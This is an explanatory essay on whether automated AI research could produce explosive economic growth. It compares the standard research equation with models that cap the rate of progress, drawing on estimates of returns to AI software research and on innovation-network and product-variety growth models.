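# Can automated research produce explosive growth if the pace of progress is bounded?

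## What explosive growth means and how growth models treat research

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth usually means economic growth of at least 30% a year, about ten times the rate in today's rich economies. Many growth models produce it once AI systems can do research and development without human help. Software is easy to copy, so the number of researchers could rise a thousandfold or more, and in these models adding researchers speeds up technological progress no matter how many there already are. Some economists now doubt that adding researchers would always have this effect.

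The economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could in ten minutes get a factory that builds robots to produce twice as many from the same inputs. Someone has to find a possible improvement, build it into the production line and test it, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this before its productivity doubles. Each round has to wait for the one before. An accurate simulator of the line would let engineers test many changes side by side, and a later generation of robots might rebuild the whole plant quickly. So Trammell is describing a limit on how much effort research can absorb today, which leaves open how fast progress could get later.

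### Exponential, doubly exponential and singular growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. Income per person in the United States has come close to this, growing at around 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). At that rate, it doubles every 35 years.

Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising without limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes two kinds that modellers often conflate. In doubly exponential growth, the percentage rate rises exponentially, so the quantity soon becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date. Singular growth makes the quantity infinite by a definite date (a finite-time singularity).

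The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 3% a year. In the exponential column, the rate stays at 3%. In the doubly exponential column, the rate itself grows by 3% a year. In the singular column, the rate is proportional to the quantity's size, which produces a hyperbola. The percentages in parentheses are the growth rates at that moment.

| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Singular |
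|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| 10 | 1.35 (3%) | 1.42 (4.0%) | 1.43 (4.3%) |
| 20 | 1.82 (3%) | 2.28 (5.5%) | 2.5 (7.5%) |
| 30 | 2.46 (3%) | 4.30 (7.4%) | 10 (30%) |
| 33 | 2.69 (3%) | 5.43 (8.1%) | 100 (300%) |
| 50 | 4.48 (3%) | 32.5 (13%) | no value: infinite in year 33.3 |
| 100 | 20.1 (3%) | 194 million (60%) | no value |

After ten years the two accelerating columns differ by less than 1%, so it would be very hard to tell them apart with only a decade of data. By year 33 they differ by a factor of 18.

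Simple models can easily produce singular growth. If the yearly gain in a quantity A is proportional to A raised to some power, then a power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 (even 1.01) gives a singularity. Doubly exponential growth needs a gain that rises more slowly than that, such as one proportional to A times the logarithm of A. Using a singular model doesn't require believing that growth will literally become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anybody in the field believes it will. The usual view is that a hyperbola might describe growth well for a while, until some factor missing from the model becomes dominant.

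"Explosive" describes how fast output grows, so it can apply to any of these shapes. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, require a year's output to exceed 130% of its highest earlier level, so that a rebound from a crash does not count. An economy growing at a steady 35% a year would meet both definitions without accelerating, while growth in the doubly exponential column accelerates for more than seventy years before it meets either.

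### What a limit on progress could mean

Hardly anyone thinks technology can improve without any limit whatever. But people who agree on that much may have quite different limits in mind.

One is a *level ceiling*, the highest level technology can reach, which physics or the nature of computation might set. Progress then follows an S-curve, fast in the middle and flat at the top. A level ceiling may slow progress very little on the way up. If the ceiling were a thousand times the starting level, technology in the table's singular column would reach it about twelve days before the date when the formula gives infinity.

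A *growth ceiling* (ḡ) is the highest percentage rate at which technology could grow, however many researchers there are. It limits how fast technology can grow, but not the level it can eventually reach. If ḡ is 10%, technology in the singular column follows its hyperbolic path until year 23, then grows exponentially at 10% a year. It reaches a thousand times its starting level around year 80 instead of year 33. Whether a growth ceiling rules out explosive growth depends on how high it is. With a ceiling of 40% a year, technology could still grow explosively.

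The factory illustrates a *ceiling on useful researchers*, a number beyond which extra people or machines can't do anything useful with the tools available. At any one moment, this ceiling also limits the speed of progress. Unlike a growth ceiling, which is fixed by definition, it can rise over time. Better simulators, faster chips and better ways of coordinating work might let the next decade's laboratories employ far more researchers at once than today's can. Trammell calls such tools and methods *parallelization technology*. If it improves quickly, the ceiling on useful researchers rises and progress can keep accelerating.

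### The standard research equation

A factory owner can double output by building a second, identical factory. Adding a second research team may not double the output of research, because the second team might repeat the first team's work and produce the same blueprint. The second copy would be nearly worthless, since any number of people can use the first at the same time. Economists call goods with this property *nonrival*, and ideas are an example.

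Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on that property. Write A for the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from given inputs, and L for the amount of research going on. Romer's equation for new ideas is then, in simplified notation,

dA/dt = δLA

where dA/dt is the rate at which technology improves and δ is a constant for the productivity of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL. A research workforce of constant size therefore produces constant exponential growth for ever, and a workforce twice as large produces growth twice as fast. Romer was candid about how much this owed to the form of the equation: unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result".

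The trouble with it is that research workforces have not stayed constant. If L grows exponentially, Romer's growth rate δL grows exponentially too, and technology follows the doubly exponential path, as Jones (1998), in *Growth*, shows with a stripped-down version of the model. The twentieth century saw nothing of the sort. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted Romer's prediction, and proposed a modified equation in which ideas become harder to find as technology advances. (Other economists explain the steady growth rate differently, by a limit on how fast research can go.) The modified version has become the standard one:

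dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Recent work on AI that improves AI, including Ord's paper and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still starts from this equation. Here L is the effective number of researchers, human or automated, working at one time, and A often stands for the quality or efficiency of AI software. The constant δ means the same as before, while the exponents λ and β are new.

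λ (lambda) measures the *returns to parallel research*: the percentage by which progress speeds up when L rises by one percent and technology stays as it is. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. Duplicated work and the effort of coordination usually push λ lower, and economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds progress up by only 41%.

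Given λ, we can calculate how many engineers it would take to double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Suppose 20 engineers would need a year. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute periods, so the work has to go 52,560 times as fast. If λ = 1, that takes 52,560 times as many engineers, or a little over a million. If λ = 0.5, it takes 52,560² times as many, or about 55 billion, which is several times the population of the earth. As long as λ is above zero, a large enough L gives any speed, and Trammell finds this feature of the standard model implausible.

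β (beta) measures the *rising difficulty of ideas*: the percentage by which the growth rate of technology falls when technology is one percent more advanced and L has not changed. The common name is the fishing-out effect, after a pond in which each fish is harder to catch than the last. Its size varies enormously between fields. For the American economy as a whole, Jones's 2021 paper gives a β of roughly 3, on the assumption that λ is 1. Each doubling of technology then cuts the growth rate from a given research effort to an eighth. For the density of transistors on computer chips, β is about 0.2, and a doubling costs only 13% of the growth rate. Even that adds up. Chip density grew by a stable 35% a year from the early 1970s, but after four decades the industry needed 18 times the research effort to achieve it.

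### Why growth depends on population

Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. Where does technology growth settle? Write g for the growth rate of technology and divide the standard equation by A:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β)

When L grows by 1%, L^λ grows by about λ%, and when A grows by 1%, A^(−β) shrinks by about β%. Over time L grows at rate n and A at rate g, so g itself changes at a percentage rate of

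λn − βg

The growing workforce pushes g up, and the rising difficulty of ideas pulls it down. A steady rate requires the two to cancel, λn = βg, which gives

g = λn/β

Technology growth also returns to this rate after a disturbance. If g is above λn/β, then λn − βg is negative and g falls. If g is below λn/β, it rises. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a research workforce growing at 3% a year, technology growth settles at 1% a year.

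The formula includes neither the productivity constant δ nor the size of the workforce. A country that permanently doubles its number of researchers progresses faster for a while and ends up with better technology than it would otherwise have had (about 26% better, if λ/β is one third), but its growth rate drifts back to where it was. Only continuing growth in L sustains growth in A. If L stopped growing, technology would still improve, but ever more slowly. With β = 3, a growth rate of 2% would halve to 1% in about 17 years and reach 0.5% after 50. Likewise, if the ceiling on useful researchers never rose and ideas kept getting harder to find, growth would dwindle towards zero, a harsher outcome than under a growth ceiling.

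As long as researchers are people, long-run growth in L must come from population growth. Jones estimated in 2021 that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950, with the rest coming from more education, better use of talent and a larger share of people in research. But these other sources run out. The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%, and a longer education raises each researcher's productivity by some amount but doesn't keep raising it year after year.

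According to Davidson, for most of history more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. As a result, growth in world output sped up from about 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE to 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. This feedback loop ended because, from about 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate.

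### When the researchers are machines

It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, but an AI researcher can be copied if there is a chip to run the copy on. Erdil and Besiroglu describe AI labour as "accumulable", meaning an economy can add to it by investing its output, as it already does with buildings and machines.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, since revised), Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The capacity of those chips had been doubling roughly every ten months for six years. If research input kept growing at that pace, n would be about 83% a year, and with λ/β at one third, the steady rate of technology growth would be close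 to 28% a year. Chip production could hardly sustain that pace for long. Still, the calculation puts technology near the threshold for explosive growth even without any feedback from better technology to more researchers. Such feedback could restore the loop that broke in the nineteenth century.

It also relies on the standard equation far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. The formula for steady growth contains only the ratio of λ to β. Trammell and Korinek point out that the best-known estimates put this ratio at about one third for the American economy but cannot establish whether both numbers are high or both are low. A λ of 1 with a β of 3 gives the same long-run growth from the same growing workforce as a λ of 0.1 with a β of 0.3, but the two pairs give very different results when the number of researchers suddenly becomes much larger. At λ = 0.1, doubling the factory's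 productivity in ten minutes would take a 49-digit number of engineers. If Trammell is right about the factory, no number would be enough, and no constant value of λ above zero can express that.

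## The case that automated research makes growth explosive

Most people who expect an explosion accept the standard research equation and ask what happens when the technology being improved also does the research. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the work of improving AI, and the stock of chips they run on stays fixed. Any acceleration must then come from software, meaning better algorithms, training data and tools for the models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this a *software intelligence explosion* in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software matters most for speed because an improved model can start work almost at once, while factories usually take years to start producing better chips.

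No company has automated all of its AI research yet. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of research and development work its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, expect AI to do most of this work within a few years and possibly all of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define an earlier milestone, *self-sustaining acceleration*, when AI can speed up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues think AI research has not reached this point but is probably getting close.

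### Closing the loop

Let A stand for how efficiently AI software runs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an automated researcher. Research input is then proportional to A, so L = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the standard equation gives

dA/dt = δ(kA)^λ A^(1−β) = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c = δk^λ. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = cA^(λ−β)

As software improves, growth slows if λ is smaller than β, stays constant if they are equal, and speeds up if λ is larger. The ratio λ/β is known as the *returns to research effort*, or r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* states this condition more intuitively: each doubling of research input must take less time than the last, even though it adds twice as much input.

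The date of the singularity takes only a little more algebra. With a research workforce growing at rate n, the growth rate g itself changes at the percentage rate λn − βg. An automated workforce grows as fast as its software improves, so n equals g and the expression becomes (λ−β)g. In other words,

dg/dt = (λ−β)g²

It is easier to follow 1/g, which measures how long a given improvement takes. It falls by λ−β per unit of time, in a straight line, and reaches zero at time

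T = 1/((λ−β)g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. With λ−β at 1 and g₀ at 3% a year, T is 33.3 years, the date at which the singular column in the earlier table ran out. The straight line also makes it easy to say how fast progress will be along the way. Progress is twice as fast as at the start when half of the time to T has passed, and ten times as fast when nine tenths of it has.

Discoveries don't arrive smoothly. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace the smooth curve with improvements that come at random times and multiply A by random amounts. The threshold in their model is still r = 1. An explosion is certain if r is above 1, though its date is random, and impossible otherwise.

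The assumption that L is proportional to A is a weaker step in the derivation. It holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a model of given ability uses compute when it runs. But much software progress instead reduces the compute needed for training, which lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips. That gives the company smarter researchers, and there is no agreed way to calculate how many ordinary researchers they are equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, and call the assumption potentially questionable.

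The assumption that L grows in proportion to A could be wrong in a way that makes an explosion more likely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a model that counts only the effective number of researchers implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If ability matters more than such a model allows, L might grow like A^c with c above 1. The condition for acceleration would then be cλ > β, which is easier to meet.

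### What the history of AI research implies about r

Rearranging the formula for steady growth, g = λn/β, gives λ/β = g/n. So if a field has progressed steadily, we can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of its technology by the growth rate of its research input, without measuring λ and β separately.

Eth and Davidson applied this reasoning to AI software. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The amount of text per dollar from running language models doubled about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware explains some of that. Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency in both training and running models doubles about every six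 months. At that pace software improves fourfold every year, and r would be below 1 only if research effort had been growing more than fourfold a year. They used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort and concluded that effort had probably grown more slowly than software had improved.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error) and language models. They measured research input by the number of papers published in each field and took the growth of software efficiency from earlier studies. They used Bayesian inference to find which parameter values fitted both, starting from assumptions under which ordinary exponential growth was the typical outcome.

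Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. For language models the 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. In the other two fields the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. On these numbers an explosion looks more likely than not, but the feedback loop could plausibly fizzle out.

Paper counts are also a rough measure of research effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out work in computer vision, but language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a neural network that owes much to that work. The data on software efficiency also give only a single average growth rate for each field, so Ho and Whitfill have to assume that progress has been constant, though reasoning models may have sped it up.

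A second measure is based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Computing accounted for roughly two thirds of research spending, so total research input, weighted by spending, grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. These figures put r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. But the measure omits academic research, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

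A harder problem for the argument is that the number of AI researchers has always grown alongside their computing power, whereas a software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen on fixed hardware. Some apparent software progress also depended on greater computing power. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. An estimate of r that credits such gains to researchers alone will be too high.

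Ho and Whitfill show how large the correction could be. Suppose 1% more computing power raises research input by two thirds of a percent, and 1% more researchers raises it by the remaining third. On fixed hardware, every estimate of r must then be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1. How much a shortage of computing power would hold back research is disputed, and other errors make the estimates too low. Most, for example, ignore improvements made after a model's main training. The historical data make an r above 1 quite plausible, but they do not settle whether r would stay above 1 on fixed hardware.

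### Ten times faster in seventeen months

If r stays above 1, the acceleration could be fast. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference between them is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

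The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. After eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues round up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

The formula for T gives almost the same answer and shows how close that answer is to the singularity. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite series of doublings takes 19.0 months in total. Nine tenths of that is 17.1 months. Li and colleagues point out that the 4.5 months could instead describe the pace at the start. The first doubling would then take 3.9 months, because progress is already speeding up, and the singularity would come after 16.65 months.

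A level ceiling would probably not interfere this early. Eight and a half doublings make software about 370 times as good as it was at the start. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI research has been automated, which is at least a factor of a million. If that is right, the ceiling is far enough away for r to stay above 1 until progress is ten times as fast, though r must eventually fall below 1.

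The date deserves much less confidence. T depends on 1/(λ−β), so if λ is only slightly larger than β, the singularity is very far off. Li and colleagues show that if λ−β can be arbitrarily close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even when averaged only over cases where an explosion is certain. Hyperbolic curves also have a poor record of predicting dates. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

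### Can doubling the researchers more than double progress?

The value of λ in this calculation, 1.40, is oddly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and that ten times as many researchers make it 25 times as fast. Two identical laboratories that never communicated could at best make progress twice as fast as one. To do better, they would have to make each other more productive by enough to outweigh the work they duplicate.

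An exponent on researchers above 1 is possible in a very small field, where a few more people may allow everyone to specialise, share tools and build on one another's results. It is much less plausible in a field that already employs thousands, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call it unrealistic. They say that the available data cannot pin down the individual exponents and hope that their ratio is more reliable. That hope is reasonable, since estimates for the American economy have the same limitation. Growing computing power may add to the problem if some of its effect shows up in the exponent on researchers.

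Progress accelerates if r is above 1, whatever λ is, but the timing depends on the difference between λ and β. The table shows results for lower values of λ, with r held at Chan and colleagues' value of 1.39 and the first doubling held at 4.5 months. The last column shows how much software has improved by the time progress is ten times as fast.

| λ | β | Progress ten times as fast after | Singularity after | Improvement in software by tenfold speed |
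|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 19 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | 26 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months | 49 months | 15-million-fold |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 18 years | 20 years | about 10^36-fold |

Capping λ at 1 delays the tenfold speed-up by only six months, so the argument doesn't depend on increasing returns to parallel work. At λ = 0.5 the speed-up takes nearly four years and requires more software improvement than the low end of Forethought's range allows. At λ = 0.1 the required improvement far exceeds even the high end, 10^16, so software would reach its level ceiling long before progress was ten times as fast. These results differ even though r is the same in every row.

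The table is too cautious because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in the number of researchers when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that jump from the amount of text AI can produce. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and on AI research tasks in one benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. This assumes that expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's.

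If research input rose a thousandfold, progress would immediately speed up by a factor of 1,000^λ, even without any feedback. That factor is about 32 if λ is 0.5, but only about 2 if λ is 0.1.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Dropping the simplifying assumption of fixed hardware strengthens the case for an explosion, because AI can also do research on chips and a richer economy can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an *innovation network*, an economy with several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. The network contains two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better chips and software make it possible to run more AI researchers, who improve chips and software further. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research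 and more chips. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

We can see how the loops add up in a much simpler economy, one without ordinary machines or buildings. If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, a 1% rise in the number of AI workers raises research input in each sector by f%. In the long run, 1% more research input makes a technology r% better. For chips, r is about 5 if λ is 1 and β is 0.2, so chips become 5f% better. For software r is 1.4, and for technology in the economy as a whole it is one third, so those improve by 1.4f% and 0.33f%. The extra AI workers also produce goods and services directly. Labour accounts for roughly 60% of output, so this adds 0.6f% to output.

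Each of these gains leads to more AI workers. Better chips and software provide more of them for the same money, and higher output provides more money to spend on them. The total is

f × (5 + 1.4 + 0.33 + 0.6) = 7.3f

If 7.3f is above 1, which happens when f is above about 14%, the original 1% rise produces a further rise of more than 1%. That rise produces a still larger one, and growth accelerates.

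The full model gives a very similar figure. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods. The effects of automation increase steeply near the threshold, so automating 8% of tasks only doubles long-run output growth.

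The threshold is low in large part because chips have been unusually responsive to research. If AI did none of the chip research in the simplified economy, the total would fall to 2.3f and the threshold would rise to 43%.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified economy, software contributes 1.4 to the total and everything else adds about 0.3, so growth would explode even without the other sectors' contribution. That contribution could decide the outcome if the estimates of r for software are too high. With an r of 0.5, software research on fixed hardware would slow down, but automating a little over 8% of the tasks in the other sectors would bring the total back above 1. The broader argument can therefore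 survive dividing r by three to correct for computing power, even though the software-only argument fails.

Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year result as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest of the economy. If they do, each additional AI worker contributes less as AI workers become abundant, and the extra growth can shrink over time. Growth in the model can still explode, but only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. An economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

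### The same λ for any number of researchers

Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure and the network simulation's six years both assume that λ stays the same however large the research workforce becomes. This assumption produces absurd results when combined with the jump in researchers, though it looks mild when the calculation starts from today's pace. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in research input makes progress about 16,000 times as fast from the start, so the singularity arrives in 53 minutes instead of 19 months. With λ at 1, it arrives in 19 hours.

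Nobody offers these numbers as a forecast. Ho and Whitfill see the same limit in AI research that Trammell sees in the factory: even infinitely many Alec Radfords would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Chan and colleagues likewise accept that the equation breaks down for extreme amounts of research, in part because hardware can run only so fast. They also note that economists have tested such models mainly against growth of a few percent a year. (The equation also lets each improvement join the research effort immediately, although training a leading model can take three months or more.)

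A smaller constant λ would only delay the singularity. With a constant λ, doubling the number of researchers from one million to two million would still speed up progress by the same proportion as doubling it from one thousand to two thousand. Trammell rejects this extrapolation. If λ shrinks as the workforce grows, an r of 1.4 estimated from human research communities may not apply to millions of machines, unless the tools for dividing up their work improve quickly enough.

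## The case that the rate of progress has a fixed ceiling

Growth theory includes models in which λ shrinks as more researchers work on the same thing. Economists built them in the 1990s to explain why productivity growth in the rich economies had stayed level or fallen while the number of scientists and engineers doing research there had risen several-fold in a few decades. Jones's answer, that ideas become harder to find, became the standard explanation. In a rival group of models, the explanation is what the additional researchers work on, and one version leads to a fixed ceiling on growth.

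### Two explanations of the same record

The most detailed evidence for Jones's answer comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which tracks research effort and its results across a range of industries, products and firms. The paper defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers behind it. In every case it examines, effort rose substantially and research productivity fell sharply. In computer chips, effort rose 18-fold while progress stayed steady, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year for four decades, halving every ten years.

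On this view, rich economies already grow about as fast as their supply of researchers allows, so automating research would speed up that growth. Trammell points out in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, have nearly always used this kind of growth model to predict the effects of advanced AI.

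The rival explanation is that a larger population develops more products. If the population doubles, and the number of researchers and the number of different products double with it, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. People benefit once from the wider choice, but growth does not speed up. Economists call models of this type second-generation or second-wave endogenous growth models, and *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) lists five from 1998 and 1999.

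One of the five comes from Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), which took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of merchant shipping. Writing in 1935, Gilfillan expected a larger population to invent faster, because it has more people to make each discovery and more people to use it. He was puzzled that the number of patents per head in the United States had not risen between 1883 and 1933. He also noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in many different ways. A book of 1901 described 20 mechanisms that did the job of the linkage James Watt designed to guide a piston rod, and another book listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. Young saw that this variety could explain why patents per head had not risen. If a bigger market produces 20 solutions where a smaller one produces ten, and each needs its own research to keep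 improving, the extra researchers may work on the extra solutions without making any solution improve faster.

The two explanations differ on what happens inside a single product line. If spreading fully explains the pattern, a constant number of researchers working on a product should keep improving it at a constant percentage rate. Bloom and colleagues found that it took a growing number, which appears to clearly favor Jones's explanation. Defenders of the product variety explanation have an answer, but it depends on how their models work.

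### Young's cost of improving a product

In Young's model, time passes in generations. For each generation, a firm that wants to sell a product has to hire labour in advance to develop it, and the amount depends on how much better than the last version the new one will be. Write s for the ratio of new quality to old, so that s = 2 means a product twice as good. The labour required is

R = f e^(μs)

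where f and μ are constants. (Young writes quality as λ, a letter that has another meaning here.) Even a product that doesn't improve at all, with s = 1, needs some labour to stay on sale.

The important part is the exponential. Let μ be 1.5, a number chosen for illustration. Making the next version three times as good instead of twice as good then takes e^1.5, or about 4.5, times the labour. Making it four times as good takes 4.5 times as much again. Turning the formula round gives the improvement that a given amount of labour can buy:

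s = ln(R/f)/μ

The improvement factor, s, rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The growth rate in turn depends on the logarithm of s, so it rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers.

Suppose firms currently employ enough labour to double quality each generation. With ten times the labour on each product, the next version would be 3.5 times as good and progress would be 1.8 times as fast. With a million times the labour, the next version would be 11 times as good and progress would be 3.5 times as fast. In the standard equation, λ is 0.48 at the starting workforce and about 0.02 at a million times that size. If λ stayed at 0.48, a million times the labour would make progress about 760 times as fast.

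Firms in the model never try anything like this, because it wouldn't pay. A better product sells more units. If σ measures how readily buyers switch between products, a 1% improvement in quality raises sales by (σ−1)%. It also raises the cost of development by μs%. A firm keeps adding quality until these two percentages are equal:

s = (σ−1)/μ

With σ at 4 and μ at 1.5, this gives the doubling per generation assumed above. Population size does not appear in the formula. A larger population makes each product more profitable for a while, but the profits attract firms with new products until each firm sells too little for entry to be worthwhile. Labour per product ends up at f e^(σ−1) whatever the population, and the number of products rises in proportion to it.

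If two identical countries start trading freely, for example, their citizens can choose from twice as many products. With σ at 4, output per person rises by 26% and then grows at the same rate as before. A subsidy that refunds a fixed share of research spending also leaves long-run growth unchanged, because it attracts more firms but gives none of them a reason to aim for a bigger improvement.

Young concedes that population growth has exactly zero effect on the rate of progress only if sales respond to quality by the same percentage however crowded the market is. If buyers in a crowded market respond less, a larger economy has more products and improves each one more slowly, so population growth could slow progress.

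Steeply diminishing returns also matter when the technology being improved supplies its own researchers. Suppose the labour available for each product grows in proportion to the product's quality, as in a software intelligence explosion. Under the standard equation with λ above β, progress reaches a singularity. Under Young's cost function, with the same illustrative numbers, progress is about 3.5 times as fast in the tenth generation as in the first, and it keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite in finite time. This result depends on generations having a fixed length, since a loop that also shortened its generations would run faster.

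### From steep costs to a ceiling

Young's equation contains no ceiling, since enough labour could in principle buy any improvement. Trammell describes an extreme case that does have one: the growth rate of efficiency in making any given product stays below some ḡ, however many people or automated researchers work on it at the same time. The motive is the same thought experiment as the robot factory, and Trammell finds the assumption reasonable. (Output could still outgrow technology, because robots can build more robots.)

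A simple formula with this property is

g = ḡL/(L + K)

where L is the number of researchers working on each product and K is a constant. When L is equal to K, growth runs at half the ceiling. As L becomes much larger than K, the fraction approaches 1 and growth approaches ḡ.

To illustrate the effect of automation, suppose the ceiling is 6% a year and growth today is 1.5%, both invented numbers. Growth is then a quarter of the ceiling, so K must be three times today's L. Ten times as many researchers would raise growth to 4.6%, and a hundred times as many to 5.8%. Reaching 90% of the ceiling, or 5.4%, requires 27 times as many. If the number of researchers on each product grows by 1% a year, that takes about 330 years. If it doubles every year, it takes less than five. If it grows as fast as AI chip capacity has recently, doubling about every ten months, it takes four years.

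Automation therefore determines how soon growth approaches 6%, but doesn't change that limit. The change would still be enormous by historical standards. After fifty years at 6%, technology would be 18 times its starting level, while at 1.5% it would only have doubled.

The example's results depend on the height of the ceiling, which is very hard to infer from experience. The table below compares the 6% ceiling with a 60% ceiling and with the standard equation, which has no ceiling. All three start at 1.5%, and I set λ to 0.75 in the standard equation so that its slope at today's workforce matches that of the example with the 6% ceiling.

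| Researchers per product, relative to today | Growth, ceiling of 6% | Growth, ceiling of 60% | Growth, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 12% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 43% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 58% | 267% |

Doubling the number of researchers gives annual growth of 2.4% with the low ceiling and 2.5% with no ceiling, a difference no economist could detect in real data. With a thousand times as many researchers as today, the economy grows at 6% a year with the low ceiling and 267% with none. An economy with the 60% ceiling would pass the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth with fewer than a hundred times today's researchers.

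Evidence from particular technologies also makes a single low ceiling unlikely. Chip density grew by 35% a year for decades, and AI software has recently become about three times as efficient each year. If ceilings exist, they must differ greatly between fields, and the ceiling for AI software must be far above any growth rate the whole economy has achieved. A software intelligence explosion depends only on progress in AI software, so a 6% ceiling on improvements to assembly lines would not prevent it.

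The formula fits the past only if the extra researchers went to new products and L hardly changed. If L meant all the researchers in the economy, an eighteenth of today's research workforce would have produced growth of only 0.1% a year, and growth would have risen steeply as research expanded, which it did not. Automated researchers might also spread out across new products. If they did, each product would keep improving at 1.5%, and automation would not bring the economy close to its ceiling. Whether this happens depends on who employs the machines. A firm whose model is already ahead of its competitors may prefer to put them all to work on the next version.

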